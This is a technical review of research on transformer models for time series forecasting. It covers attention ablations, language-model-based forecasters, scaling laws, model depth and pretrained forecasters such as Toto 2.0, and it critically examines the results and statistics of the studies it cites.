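Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) argue in *Why Attention Fails* that forecasting transformers degenerate into MLPs, with the feed-forward layers doing nearly all the useful computation. They retrained models with four substitutes for the matrix of attention weights. A zero matrix removes attention's output, and an identity matrix lets each token attend only to itself, so neither passes information between tokens. An averaging matrix gives every token the same weight, and a trainable matrix has learned weights that are the same for every window. The last two mix tokens, but without regard to their content.

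With the zero matrix, the error at H = 96 fell from 0.404 to 0.384 on ETTh1 and from 0.162 to 0.152 on Weather. At H = 720 on ETTh1, it fell from 0.559 to 0.467, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.069 to 0.005. So attention made the model less accurate and less stable on a small dataset.

The paper prints identical tables for PatchTST and iTransformer, so it is unclear which model these figures describe. The errors with attention left in are about 5% to 10% higher than those the paper lists elsewhere for PatchTST, so the figures may be iTransformer's.

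Liang and colleagues also altered models that they had already trained. They added noise to the attention scores and blended the resulting weights with a plain average over the T tokens:

A′ = (1 − α) softmax(scores + noise) + α / T

At α = 1, none of the learned weights remain. The error hardly changed at any setting, whereas similar disturbances to the feed-forward layers raised it sharply. Deleting PatchTST's position encodings after training also left the error unchanged at 0.142, probably because the model's last layer already accounts for the patches' order.

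Results for Timer, a transformer pretrained on many series, fit the argument less well. The table shows its MSE with each substitute.

| Dataset | Attention | Average | Identity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.133 | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Traffic | 0.350 | 0.358 | 0.397 | 0.394 |
| ETTh1 | 0.368 | 0.365 | 0.382 | 0.393 |
| Weather | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.171 |

Removing attention raised Timer's error by 16% on Electricity and 13% on Traffic, but replacing it with averaging raised the error by only about 2%. Timer therefore depends on passing information between patches but gains little from weighting some patches more than others. It probably relies on attention to combine patches because, unlike PatchTST, it has no final layer that joins them all. Results for Lag-Llama, another pretrained model, were erratic. Removing attention raised its error score from 0.015 to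 0.059 on exchange rates but lowered it from 0.120 to 0.072 on hospital data.

According to the paper, the problem is the linear layer that turns each patch into a vector, because it cannot produce a representation in which attention would find meaningful similarities. Freezing this layer at its random starting values changed PatchTST's error by no more than 0.001 on seven datasets, so training it makes little difference. But non-linear replacements did no better on the Weather dataset, and Liang's group accepts that the problem must be more fundamental.

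### Replacing the language model inside a forecaster

Some forecasters pass a time series through a language model trained on text. Mingtian Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three such forecasters: OneFitsAll and CALF, built on GPT-2, and Time-LLM, built on LLaMA. They simplified each one by removing the language model or replacing it with one attention layer or one transformer block, then retrained the rest. They made 26 comparisons for each forecaster, using 13 datasets and two error measures. At least one simplified version had lower error than the original in all 26 for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

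Those counts compare the best of three alternatives with one original, which favours the alternatives. Compared only with the version that has no language model, OneFitsAll has a lower MSE on six datasets, a higher MSE on six and the same MSE on one. Even so, the language models add a lot of computation for little gain in accuracy. Time-LLM has 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train on Weather, while the simplified versions took about two minutes. Pretraining on text did not help either. CALF gave the best result in 8 of 16 comparisons when its language model started from random weights and in 3 when it started from pretrained weights.

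The experiment also happens to isolate the effect of attention. Without its language model, OneFitsAll consists of instance normalisation, patches and two consecutive linear layers, which together make a linear forecaster. The other versions add attention and keep everything else the same. The table shows the MSE averaged over horizons.

| Dataset | No language model | One attention layer | One transformer block | GPT-2 |
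|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.439 | 0.415 | 0.409 | 0.420 |
| Electricity | 0.165 | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Weather | 0.245 | 0.226 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
| ILI | 1.960 | 1.763 | 1.830 | 1.871 |
| ETTm1 | 0.358 | 0.369 | 0.369 | 0.362 |
| ETTh2 | 0.356 | 0.375 | 0.367 | 0.353 |
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.525 | 0.417 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.323 | 0.350 | 0.387 | 0.357 |

Adding a transformer block reduces the error by 7% on Traffic and 5% on Electricity, but raises it by 26% on ETTh1 and 20% on Exchange-Rate. In Time-LLM, the block helps and hurts on the same datasets. This pattern is evidence against attention being useless for forecasting in general. It fits the explanation that attention needs a lot of data, except that attention also helps on ILI, which has the shortest record. However, ILI's results are the least reliable in the table because its test period is so short.

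Tan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 10% of the training data to see whether language models help when data are scarce. In Time-LLM, the transformer block's disadvantage against the version with no language model grew from 3% to 16% on ETTm1 and from almost nothing to 16% on ETTm2. On Electricity, a 6% advantage became a 3% disadvantage. The block's relative performance improved only on ETTh1 and ETTh2, and only slightly. In CALF, its relative performance worsened on all seven datasets, by at most about three percentage points. They do not discuss this comparison, but it is direct evidence that scarce data hurts even a single transformer block more than a simpler model.

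### Varying every module at once

The results of an ablation on one model may depend on that model's other parts. In *TIMERECIPE*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) therefore tested more than 100 combinations of modules in over 10,000 experiments, averaging the results over four random seeds. Each combination may include instance normalisation, decomposition into trend and remainder, both or neither. Its input is either the raw values or tokens that represent time steps, patches, whole channels or frequencies. The main network is an MLP, a transformer or a recurrent network (which reads its input one step at a time), and works either across time or across features.

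The best type of network depended on the dataset. On ETTh1 at H = 96, an MLP with patches had the lowest error, 0.376, compared with 0.381 for the best transformer. MLPs and recurrent networks also led in most other ETT settings and on Exchange-Rate. On Electricity, a transformer with one token per channel, the same design as iTransformer, ranked first at all four horizons. Patch transformers ranked first at three of the four horizons on ILI, a short dataset on which attention also helped in another, independent study.

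On some datasets, instance normalisation mattered more consistently than the type of network. At every ILI horizon, all ten top-ranked combinations used it, although it made forecasts worse on PEMS, a group of traffic datasets. The benefit of decomposition followed a less clear pattern. It helped more on series with small shifts in level when models forecast several channels, but more on series with large shifts when they forecast only one.

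The study's main result is that at least one new combination beat the best existing design in 92 of 102 settings, with 5.4% less error on average. The count is weak evidence that the new combinations are better, because if all the combinations were equally good and about ten of the hundred were existing designs, a new one would come first about 90% of the time by chance.

Zhao and colleagues also related each module's ranking to properties of the data. When models forecast several channels, transformers ranked higher on data with strong seasonal cycles and similar channels. The reported p-values are tiny, but the analysis counts many results from the same few datasets as separate evidence, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

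### Whether models use other channels

iTransformer uses attention to link the channels. If Liang's duplicated table does belong to iTransformer, the model's forecasts on the ETT and Weather datasets improved when it could use only each channel's own history.

There is also evidence that using information from other channels can improve forecasts. *MICA* (2026) adds attention between channels to transformers that otherwise treat each channel separately, which reduced error by 5.4% on average and by 25.4% on the dataset that improved most. According to *In-context Time Series Predictor* (2024), transformers whose tokens combine all the channels at one time step do well when the channels strongly depend on each other and overfit when they do not.

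Similar channels may not help predict each other. If two road sensors always rise and fall together, the second adds almost nothing to a forecast based on the first sensor's own past. This may be why Brigato and colleagues found no advantage for iTransformer on datasets with more similar channels. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes between whether channels are related, whether one helps predict another, and whether a trained model uses it to do so. To test whether a model uses a channel, the paper replaces that channel's history with other histories, each kept in its original time order, and measures how the model's forecasts change.

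### Superposition in a trained PatchTST

Language models appear to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A layer with two neurons can represent three features by giving each its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. The directions overlap, so the features interfere if several are active at once, but the scheme works if usually only one is active. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) looked for superposition in PatchTST, reasoning that a model that forecasts well without superposition is not using the rich representations that make transformers good at language.

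The model had a single transformer layer and a 336-step window, and the study covered eight benchmarks at four horizons. Yıldırım examined the feed-forward part, which has 32 neurons for the ETT sets and up to 256 for Electricity. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the neurons' activations x from a list of features f, most of which should be zero at any one time. Training minimises

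‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the second term penalises active features. If many features share a few neurons, an autoencoder with more room for features should separate them and preserve the forecast better.

Yıldırım trained autoencoders with half as many features as neurons, the same number, and four times as many, and then ran PatchTST on the reconstructed activations. The forecast error differed by only 0.214% on average between the smallest and the largest. In a second test, multiplying the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by 0.031 on average and at most 0.061 on the standardised scale. A third test counted features that never became active, since unused capacity would suggest there was nothing left to separate. More than half went unused on Traffic at three horizons, but at most 7% did on the other datasets, so this test gives the conclusion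 little support.

A simpler test in the paper's appendix is more informative about why linear models do well. Yıldırım set all the feed-forward activations in the trained model to zero, leaving attention, the connections that bypass each layer, and the linear output layer. The error rose by 131% on Electricity at H = 96, 55% on Weather and 40% on Traffic, but on the four ETT sets it changed by between −1% and 8% at every horizon. PatchTST therefore makes little use of its main non-linear component on the ETT sets.

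This also weakens the autoencoder test, because if deleting the activations hardly matters on the ETT sets, reconstructing them slightly better cannot matter much either. The test is more informative on Electricity, Weather and Traffic, where the largest autoencoder did better than the smallest in 11 of 12 settings, though usually by less than half a percentage point.

The simplified model is also least suitable for studying Traffic, the benchmark where PatchTST most reliably beats linear models. The simplified model's error there at H = 96 was 0.390, compared with 0.367 for the published PatchTST and 0.385 for Ait Yahia's exact linear fit. Since it did no better than a linear model, it cannot show what gives PatchTST its advantage. The study did not examine attention and used only one random seed. Yıldırım also cites two studies that found interpretable features in Chronos, a family of much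 larger pretrained forecasting models, so the result may apply only to small models trained on one benchmark.

### Tasks on which attention should matter

An ablation that finds no effect is more convincing if the same method finds one where attention matters. Liang's group ran this check on a vision transformer, which classifies images by treating square patches as tokens. Replacing the attention weights in all eight of its blocks with plain averages reduced its accuracy from 89.8% to 33.4%. Replacing them in only the first four blocks reduced accuracy to 82.1%, and in only the last four to 44.2%. The method can therefore detect useful attention, and it found very little in the trained PatchTST.

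Liang and colleagues built an artificial series that should reward attention, to test whether the benchmarks were to blame. A pulse appears every 80 steps on top of a sine wave, and its height depends on the previous pulse's height, under partly random rules. The window held 21 patches, four or five of which contained a pulse. A good forecaster would find the latest pulse and apply the rule. PatchTST gave patches with and without pulses nearly the same attention, and often predicted a height of about 1 where the rule required 2. This suggests that the benchmarks are not the only problem, but the paper reports no other model on this task, so the cause could be the training or the set-up instead of attention.

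An older experiment had the opposite result. *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer* (2019), which introduced LogTrans, used artificial series whose last 24 steps depended on how the heights of two waves at the start compared. Up to 168 irrelevant steps separated the waves from those last steps. With 4,500 training series, a transformer stayed accurate as the gap grew, while DeepAR, a recurrent network, became much worse. Garcia and Remy's transformer also learned a rule that no linear model could represent. Attention can evidently learn to forecast when it suits the data and there are enough examples. But the waves in the 2019 task were always at the start of the series, so the transformer could learn to attend to a fixed position, whereas the pulses in Liang's series moved from window to window.

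## Changing the amount of data, the model size and the depth

If transformers lose to linear models because the datasets are too small, a transformer's error should fall faster than a linear model's as the training set grows, and eventually drop below it. Zeng and colleagues removed less than a third of the training data from one of the largest benchmarks, which was too narrow a test to reveal this. Later studies varied the amount of data much more, and others changed the width or depth of networks on a fixed dataset.

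### How error falls as data grow

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, trained models on growing portions of the standard benchmarks and forecast 192 steps ahead. They used NLinear, MLPs, iTransformer and the convolutional network ModernTCN. In each case the error followed the curve

error = A + B / D^α

where D is the number of training examples, A is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and α sets how quickly the rest disappears. With α = 1, doubling the data halves the part above A. With α = 0.1, it removes only 7% of it.

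The linear model, the convolutional network and the transformer all benefit from more data. But the curves don't reliably show which model is better for a given amount of data, because Shi and colleagues gave iTransformer four blocks of width 512 on the large datasets and a single block of width 192 on the small ones.

Each portion also came from the start of the training record, so larger portions included more recent data. To see whether this mattered, the researchers trained NLinear on 10% of the Weather training set, starting from four different points. The average errors were between 0.221 and 0.223, so timing made almost no difference there, though it might on ETTh1 or ETTh2, whose levels drift. The check also shows that a linear forecaster can need little data. With only about 26 days of readings, NLinear had about the same error as DLinear did in 2022 after training on the whole set.

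### Plentiful and scarce data

To explain these curves, Shi and colleagues describe each look-back window with d numbers, one for each independent pattern needed to reconstruct it. A longer window has a larger d. They assume that a model divides the space of possible windows into N pieces and makes a separate linear forecast in each. N is 1 for a linear forecaster and larger for a more flexible network.

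When every piece contains many training examples, the avoidable error is approximately

K²d²N^(−4/d) / 4π² + Ndσ² / D

where σ² is the variance of the noise and K measures how sharply the best forecasting rule bends. The first term is representation error, which comes from approximating a curved rule with straight pieces. The second is estimation error. It is the familiar least-squares cost, with N sets of d weights to estimate instead of one. With d = 20, going from one piece to 32 halves the first term and multiplies the second by 32.

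If the best rule is linear, K is zero and extra pieces only add estimation error. Near-linear data and scarce data are therefore not rival explanations in this theory, since either can make a flexible model lose. Setting the error with N pieces equal to the error with one piece gives the amount of data at which the flexible model catches up:

D = 4π²(N − 1)σ² / [K²d(1 − N^(−4/d))]

A transformer needs more data to beat a linear model when the series is noisier or the transformer is larger, and less when the relationship between past and future values is more strongly nonlinear. We therefore have no reason to expect the transformer to overtake the linear model at the same dataset size on traffic and on exchange rates.

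The second regime begins when the pieces contain so few examples that the model memorises them. Its forecast for a new window then copies what followed the most similar training window, and the avoidable error is approximately

G²dD^(−2/d) / 4π

where G measures how fast the best forecast changes as the window changes. The number of pieces no longer matters, and extra data help very slowly. With d = 20, halving this error takes 1,024 times as much data, whereas doubling the data is enough to halve the estimation error in the first regime. The formula is probably too optimistic, because it leaves out the noise in the copied future, which Shi and colleagues mention in their derivation. As Andreoletti's argument about copying showed, that noise alone doubles the unavoidable error.

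The ratio D / NL roughly separates the two regimes, because overlapping windows of length L supply only about D / L independent examples. On ETTh1 with a 336-hour window, the ratio is about 24 for a linear model and 0.75 for a model with 32 pieces. Shi and colleagues accordingly expect linear models to have plentiful data even on ETTh1, and they place iTransformer on Traffic in the same regime. They place an MLP with a short window in the scarce regime, although the ratio predicts the opposite. The theory is a rough guide, since it assumes pieces of equal size and does not model attention.

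### The best window depends on the amount of data

A longer window contains more history but also raises d, which makes the forecasting rule harder to estimate. For a flexible model with plentiful data, the best d is proportional to

(D / Nσ²)^(1/a)

where a measures how quickly the variance of the patterns falls from the strongest to the weakest. If a = 1.5, eight times as much data quadruples the best d. When data are scarce, the best d grows only as ln D / ln ln D, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises it by about a third.

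In the experiments, the best window for a fixed model grew longer with more training data, which agrees with the main prediction. The best window also depended heavily on the dataset. The same linear model did best with more than 300 hourly time steps of history on ETTh1, even with 11% of that dataset's training data, but with fewer than 30 daily time steps on Exchange-Rate with all of its training data. Wider versions of ModernTCN had shorter best windows, as the formula predicts for large N.

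Shi and colleagues also compressed a 336-step window to fewer values before passing it to an MLP. Compression reduced the error on Weather, where the best compressed length grew with the amount of data. On Traffic, which has far more training examples, compression could increase the error.

The transformers of 2022 may have failed to improve with longer windows because they were too large for the available data. If so, a smaller transformer or a longer record would have made the extra history useful. Shi and colleagues recommend comparing each model at its own best window, much as tuned linear forecasters already use different windows for different series.

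### A measured crossover

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case of a transformer overtaking a linear model as data increase, in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*. They trained DLinear and a compact PatchTST, both with a 96-step window, on artificial series of three lengths. In the first process, each value is a fraction of the previous one (apparently 0.3 or −0.3) plus noise. In the second, each value depends in the same way on the value eight steps earlier. In the third, the threshold process, each value depends only on whether the previous one was positive or negative, so the best forecast is not linear.

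Each score below is the model's mean distance from the best one-step forecast, divided by that of a forecast that repeats the last value. The scores are averages over three random seeds.

| Training steps | Model | One step back | Eight steps back | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | DLinear | 0.279 | 0.325 | 0.352 |
| 1,024 | PatchTST | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.371 |
| 4,096 | DLinear | 0.162 | 0.177 | 0.253 |
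| 4,096 | PatchTST | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.204 |
| 8,192 | DLinear | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.228 |
| 8,192 | PatchTST | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.187 |

PatchTST overtakes DLinear between 1,024 and 4,096 steps on all three processes, as the data-scarcity explanation predicts, but DLinear's early lead means little. If the fraction was 0.3, always forecasting the mean would score 0.30 on the first process and about 0.29 and 0.36 on the others. With 1,024 steps, PatchTST did worse than this baseline every time, and DLinear did clearly better only on the first process.

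The crossover also depends on which linear model PatchTST is compared with. DLinear estimates a weight for each of the 96 past values, although the first process needs only one. For that process, the least-squares formula predicts scores of about 0.17 with 4,096 steps and 0.12 with 8,192, close to DLinear's actual 0.162 and 0.126, so nearly all of DLinear's remaining error is estimation error. A regression on the last value alone would score about 0.03 with 1,024 steps, far better than PatchTST with eight times as much data. On the threshold process, no linear rule can score much below 0.19, and PatchTST only just reached that level with 8,192 steps.

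So the transformer overtook a linear model that had too many weights for the task. A linear model with a penalty on its weights or a shorter window might never have fallen behind on the first two processes.

### Real records of up to 8,192 steps

On real data, Dai and colleagues found no crossover between the linear model and the transformer as the training history grew. They trained DLinear and the ordinary PatchTST on 23 forecasting tasks from 15 datasets, including electricity, weather, road traffic and computer servers. They divided each model's error by that of a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle. With 1,024 steps of training history and a horizon of 96, DLinear scored 1.042 and PatchTST 0.885. With 8,192 steps, the scores were 0.931 and 0.833. PatchTST's lead therefore shrank from 15% to 11%, whereas the data-scarcity explanation implies that more data should help the transformer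 more.

However, both models forecast from only the last 96 steps, and linear models often need a longer window. A second experiment kept the same horizon but varied both the window length and the amount of training history.

| Model | 96-step window, 4,096 steps of history | 96-step window, 8,192 steps of history | 512-step window, 4,096 steps of history | 512-step window, 8,192 steps of history |
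|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 1.043 | 1.040 | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| Compact PatchTST | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.892 |
| PatchTST | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

With the 512-step window, PatchTST's lead over DLinear falls from 12% to between 2.5% and 4%, and the compact PatchTST loses to DLinear. As the history doubles, PatchTST's lead grows from 2.5% to 3.9%, and the compact version's deficit shrinks from 1.7% to 0.9%. These changes are consistent with the data-scarcity explanation, but they are small.

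DLinear's error also differs between the two experiments. With the same history of 8,192 steps and the same 96-step window, it was 0.931 in the first and 1.040 in the second. In the first, the researchers retrained each model on the whole record after choosing the training length. In the second, they used a common limit on training and did not retrain. These differences in procedure had a larger effect on the error than doubling the data did.

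The history lengths also understate the amount of training data. Each model learned from all the series in a task, so a task with hundreds of series supplied hundreds of records. The results therefore show the effect of having short records rather than few records. Tan, Merrill and colleagues ran an experiment that better matches the small benchmarks, keeping only 10% of the training data. Adding a transformer block usually became less favourable with this reduced data.

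### A diagnosis that did not vary the data

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence Complementor*, also blame limited data. Among the trained transformers they compared, those with more varied internal representations had lower errors on Weather and ETTm1. They argue that transformers cannot learn rich representations from so few examples, particularly when the test period differs from the training period. But they never changed the size of a training set, and they compared only a handful of architectures that differ in many other ways, so their results cannot separate the effect of scarce data from that of poor design.

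Chen and colleagues' remedy is to add three learned sequences to the patches of each window, so that attention can use them as well as the data. Adding them to iTransformer reduced its error by an average of 2.4% over six datasets, ranging from 0.9% on ETTm2 to 3.8% on Exchange-Rate. Chen and colleagues argue that the sequences supply information about the future. After training, however, the sequences are the same for every window, so they cannot contain information about any particular window's future. The gains must come from how the sequences change the computation or the training.

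An appendix to the paper cites Zeng's group for evidence that transformers overtake linear models with slightly more data. The 2022 experiment with the shortened Traffic record did not find this, and it included no linear model.

### Wider and larger models on one dataset

Shi and colleagues found that widening a network reduced error along the same kind of curve, A + B / W^α for width W, as long as the network was small for its dataset. On ETTm1, widening ModernTCN eventually made its forecasts worse. They attribute this to overfitting, which they say happens when regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, is too weak. ModernTCN has no attention, so a larger model can do worse even without it.

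Making a transformer larger can greatly increase its error. In *A Comparative Study of Pruning Methods in Transformer-based Time Series Forecasting* (2024), a plain transformer with 10.5 million parameters had an MSE of 0.502 on ETTm2 at a horizon of 192 steps. A version with 0.37 million parameters had an MSE of 0.310, which is 38% lower. ETTm2's training set has about 242,000 values across its seven channels, so the larger model had more than 40 parameters for every value. Even the smaller model's error at 192 steps was higher than the average errors of TimeBase, SparseTSF and FITS over horizons of up to 720 steps.

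On a larger set of electricity data from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the order reversed, with the 10.5-million-parameter model scoring 0.1787 and a smaller one 0.1810. This contrast fits the theory, but the tests were not equally demanding, because the smaller model on the ENTSO-E data still had 4.6 million parameters.

The same study also pruned trained models, which means removing some of their weights. On ETTm1, pruning reduced the transformer's error from 0.726 to 0.687, but further training of the pruned model raised it to 0.775, as one would expect from overfitting. Pruning does not help every model, since it raised Informer's error from 0.804 to 0.939.

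Li, Chen and Tang (2025), in *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?*, make a broader case against large models. They compare ALinear, a small linear model, with ten others on seven single-channel benchmarks, with a 96-step window. Like DLinear, ALinear splits the window into a trend and a remainder, but it adjusts the split and the weight on each part to the forecast horizon. It has

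2HL + 2H + 4

parameters, or 186,244 for a horizon of 960 steps. That is only four more than DLinear would have with the same window.

Forecasting 720 hours ahead on ETTh1, ALinear had an error of 0.084, PatchTST 0.099 and DLinear 0.202. Once trained, ALinear and DLinear both compute a weighted sum of the input window plus a constant, so they can make the same forecasts. The large gap between their errors must come from training. NLinear had already reached an error of 0.080 on this task in 2022, with a longer window.

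Li and colleagues state that ALinear was the best model in 71.4% of settings, but in their own results, another model has a lower MSE in at least 18 of 48. These include the four shortest horizons on Traffic. At 96 hours, for example, the convolutional network TimesNet scored 0.149 and ALinear 0.256. The comparison shows that a small model can be competitive, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a given architecture grows.

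Dai's experiment includes a more direct comparison of that kind, between two versions of PatchTST. The larger version's error was 4% to 8% below the compact version's in all four settings, even though no record was longer than 8,192 steps. Having many records for each task probably helped.

### Depth

Depth could matter separately from the total number of parameters, because an additional layer works on the results of the previous one, while a wider layer does more computation at once. Few studies vary the number of layers with everything else fixed, and on the small benchmarks extra layers nearly always add parameters too.

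The survey *Transformers in Time Series* (2022) compared several forecasting transformers with different numbers of layers and found that three to six often worked best. Transformers for language and images commonly had 12 to 128. Later results on individual benchmarks are similar:

- *FAITH* (2024) tested one to seven layers of frequency-based attention on ETTm2. Beyond the first layer, the reductions in error were all below 0.32%.
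- Li and colleagues added encoder and decoder layers to existing models on ETTm1, at a horizon of 960 steps, and saw no significant improvement.
- *Frozen in Time* (2025) tested three to ten layers on ETTh1, in a transformer that leaves some layers at their random starting values. The error was lowest with four to six layers and then rose.

*Frozen in Time* attributes the rise in test error to overfitting. That is plausible on such a short record, but the error could also have risen because the deeper network was harder to train.

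*When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) tested transformers with up to 24 layers, first trained on unlabelled series. Forecasts did not improve beyond eight layers, and on ETTh1 they became worse with one of the training methods. The paper leaves open in one passage whether overfitting or training caused this, but in another it argues against a training problem because even the 24-layer models converged. But convergence shows only that the loss had stopped falling, and the experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation had already shown that the same network can produce very different forecasts depending on how it is trained.

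Yıldırım compared a one-layer PatchTST with the published three-layer version. The two models' errors were nearly identical on Weather and Electricity and close on ETTm2 (0.171 against 0.165 at H = 96), but differed more on Traffic and ETTh2. Since the published model's settings also varied by dataset, the gaps may not be due to depth. These studies suggest that a few layers are usually enough on the standard benchmarks, but they don't establish why adding more doesn't help.

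### Large pooled collections

The pattern changes when a transformer learns from many unrelated series at once. In *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) collected about 8 billion values from 30 million series across 38 sources. They trained transformers with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, each with a 256-step window. Error fell approximately as a power of the number of parameters, over nearly five orders of magnitude. It also fell with more computation and, for a model with about 20 million parameters, with more data over four orders of magnitude.

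These results are for next-step forecasts, and the study trained no linear models. The results show that transformers keep improving on such data as they get larger, but they do not show when a transformer overtakes a linear forecaster. Edwards and colleagues expect better next-step forecasts to improve longer ones, and show examples, but they did not measure scaling at long horizons.

A clear scaling curve appeared only when the data was reduced in a way that preserved its diversity, with every source keeping its share of the total. This was done by shortening long series and randomly dropping short ones. The number of values alone therefore seems to be a poor measure of how much a model can learn from a dataset.

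Depth also helps on pooled data. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) varied a pretrained model's depth from 4 to 20 layers at a width of 1,024, and its width from 384 to 1,024 at 20 layers. Error fell steadily as either increased. At similar parameter counts, deep, narrow models did better than shallow, wide ones, which is some of the best evidence that depth matters apart from size. Edwards and colleagues found that the ratio of width to layers had little effect below about 100, but performance dropped steeply above that. The two results are compatible because the shallowest model in the 2026 study had a ratio of 256.

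Dai and colleagues then looked for a single formula that would fit 21 pretrained models on the 23 tasks from their other experiments. With P for the number of active parameters in millions, and R for the error relative to repeating the last seasonal cycle, they obtained

ln R = 0.966 + 0.043 ln H − 0.362 ln L − 0.0018 ln P ln L + 0.022 (ln L)²

Because of the term that combines P and L, a larger model benefits more from a long window. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold reduces the error by about 2% with 128 steps of history and 3.8% with 8,192. Longer windows help less and less, and the formula's best length for a model with 100 million parameters is about 4,200 steps. The formula is a scaling law, but it has no term for the amount of training data.

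The researchers refitted the formula without Toto 2.0, a family of five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. The refitted formula predicted the family's average errors to within 1.1% with 2,048 steps of history and 1.5% with 4,096. These gaps are small compared with the difference of about 9% that the formula implies between the smallest and largest models. But including model size made little difference to the formula's accuracy overall. On the full set of controlled results, the average prediction error was 10.1% with model size and 10.0% without it. On separate public results, it was 12.8% with size and 13.0% without.

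### Why size hurts in one setting and helps in the other

In Shi and colleagues' theory, using more pieces reduces representation error but increases estimation error. Pooling data changes both errors. The largest model in Edwards's study had about 80 training values per parameter, whereas the large transformer on ETTm2 had more than 40 parameters per training value. Additional parameters therefore increase estimation error much less on the pooled data.

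Large datasets that mix sources also contain more rules to learn. Road traffic, river flow and sales follow different rules, so one set of linear weights would have to be a compromise between them. A larger model can learn more of these rules and use the recent history to determine which to apply. On a single benchmark, one linear rule may already be close to the best available, so extra flexibility mostly fits noise. This may also be why diversity mattered so much in Edwards's experiments, since data from a new source can add a rule instead of improving the estimate of one the model has already learned.

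A larger model can forecast a new series less accurately than a small one, even when both are trained on the same large pooled collection. In *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025), researchers replaced a 12-layer transformer with a single linear layer and reduced the model's internal width from 768 to 32. The small model made better zero-shot forecasts of ETTh2 and ETTm2. The researchers suggest that it did better because it relied more on recent values. They describe both datasets as noisy, with behaviour that shifts over time, so the result may not hold more widely.

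## Whether pretraining on other series removes the disadvantage

The transformers that lost to linear models in 2022 had each learned from a single dataset. A pretrained forecasting model first learns from a huge number of other series and then forecasts a new one with no further training. Nearly all the evidence so far that transformers forecast small datasets badly comes from models trained only on those datasets, so it may not apply to pretrained ones. Pretrained transformers now beat standard statistical methods on broad benchmarks, which counts against a general weakness on small datasets, but their advantage is much less clear on records of only one or two hundred values.

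### How a pretrained forecaster handles a new series

Toto 2.0, from the monitoring company Datadog, is a typical recent example. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) trained it on stretches of 4,096 steps, cut into patches of 32, by hiding random runs of patches and having the model predict their contents. It forecasts in the same way. To forecast 96 steps, it adds three empty patches, marked as missing, to the end of the window and fills in all three in one pass.

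Like most recent pretrained models, Toto 2.0 forecasts several quantiles for each future step instead of a single value. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a level that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. For quantile τ, forecast q and outcome y, the training error is

loss = τ(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise

At τ = 0.9, a forecast 10 units too low has a loss of 9, and one 10 units too high has a loss of 1. Minimizing the loss therefore raises the forecast q until only a tenth of the outcomes lie above it. The current benchmarks score both quantile forecasts like this one and a point forecast, usually the median.

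The larger Toto models were trained on about 5 trillion values, whereas ETTh1's training set has about 60,000 across its seven channels. Datadog's own measurements, such as processor load and response times, made up 42.5% of Toto's training data, and the rest was synthetic. The weights stay fixed when the model forecasts a new series, so the length of that series no longer limits how many parameters can be trained.

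A new series can also be shorter than the model's usual window. The pretrained model PatchTST-FM, for example, pads a short series with the series' mean and treats the padding as missing, according to IBM's *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card*. PatchTST-FM has the same general design as PatchTST but about 260 million parameters.

Pretraining helps reduce the estimation error that comes from fitting a model to a short record. Ridge regression assumes that the weights are small, whereas a pretrained model learns its assumptions from other series, such as that hourly data usually have a daily cycle or that a jump in level usually lasts. If the new series resembles those used in pretraining, these assumptions make up for data that the short record lacks.

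### Why one linear rule cannot serve many processes

A single autoregression needs only a linear rule, but a pretrained model has to forecast series that follow many different rules, and nobody tells it which one it faces. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, show that the forecast with the lowest squared error is then a weighted average:

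forecast = Σₖ P(process k | window) × (the forecast that process k implies)

The model has to infer the probabilities from the window, and this makes the whole rule non-linear even if every process is linear.

They work through a case with two autoregressions of order 2, but the calculation is simpler with order 1. Take the earlier mixture in which half of all series follow xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + ε and the other half follow xₜ₊₁ = −0.9xₜ + ε, where ε is normal noise with a variance of 1. For each pair of neighbouring values, the ratio of the two likelihoods is exp(1.8xₜxₜ₊₁). Over the whole window, the odds in favour of the first process are therefore exp(1.8S), where

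S = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_{L−1}x_L

Putting these odds into the weighted average gives the best forecast:

x̂ = 0.9 tanh(0.9S) x_L

Because tanh rises from −1 to 1, the forecast uses a weight near 0.9 when neighbouring values tend to have the same sign and near −0.9 when they tend to have opposite signs. For the window (1, 1), S is 1, the odds are about 6 to 1, and the forecast is 0.64. For (2, 2), S is 4, the odds are over 1,300 to 1, and the forecast is 1.80. Doubling the inputs nearly triples the forecast, which no linear rule can do.

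A window of one value has no neighbouring values to compare, so both processes are equally likely and the best forecast is zero. The error of that forecast is 5.26 times the noise variance, even though each process depends on only one past value. Butera and colleagues prove more generally that if the last P values do not reveal which process of order P produced them, a model needs more than P values to reach the lowest possible error.

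When S is small, tanh(0.9S) is close to 0.9S, and the best forecast has the form αSx_L. The one-parameter attention layer in Zhou and colleagues' analysis computes a forecast of this form.

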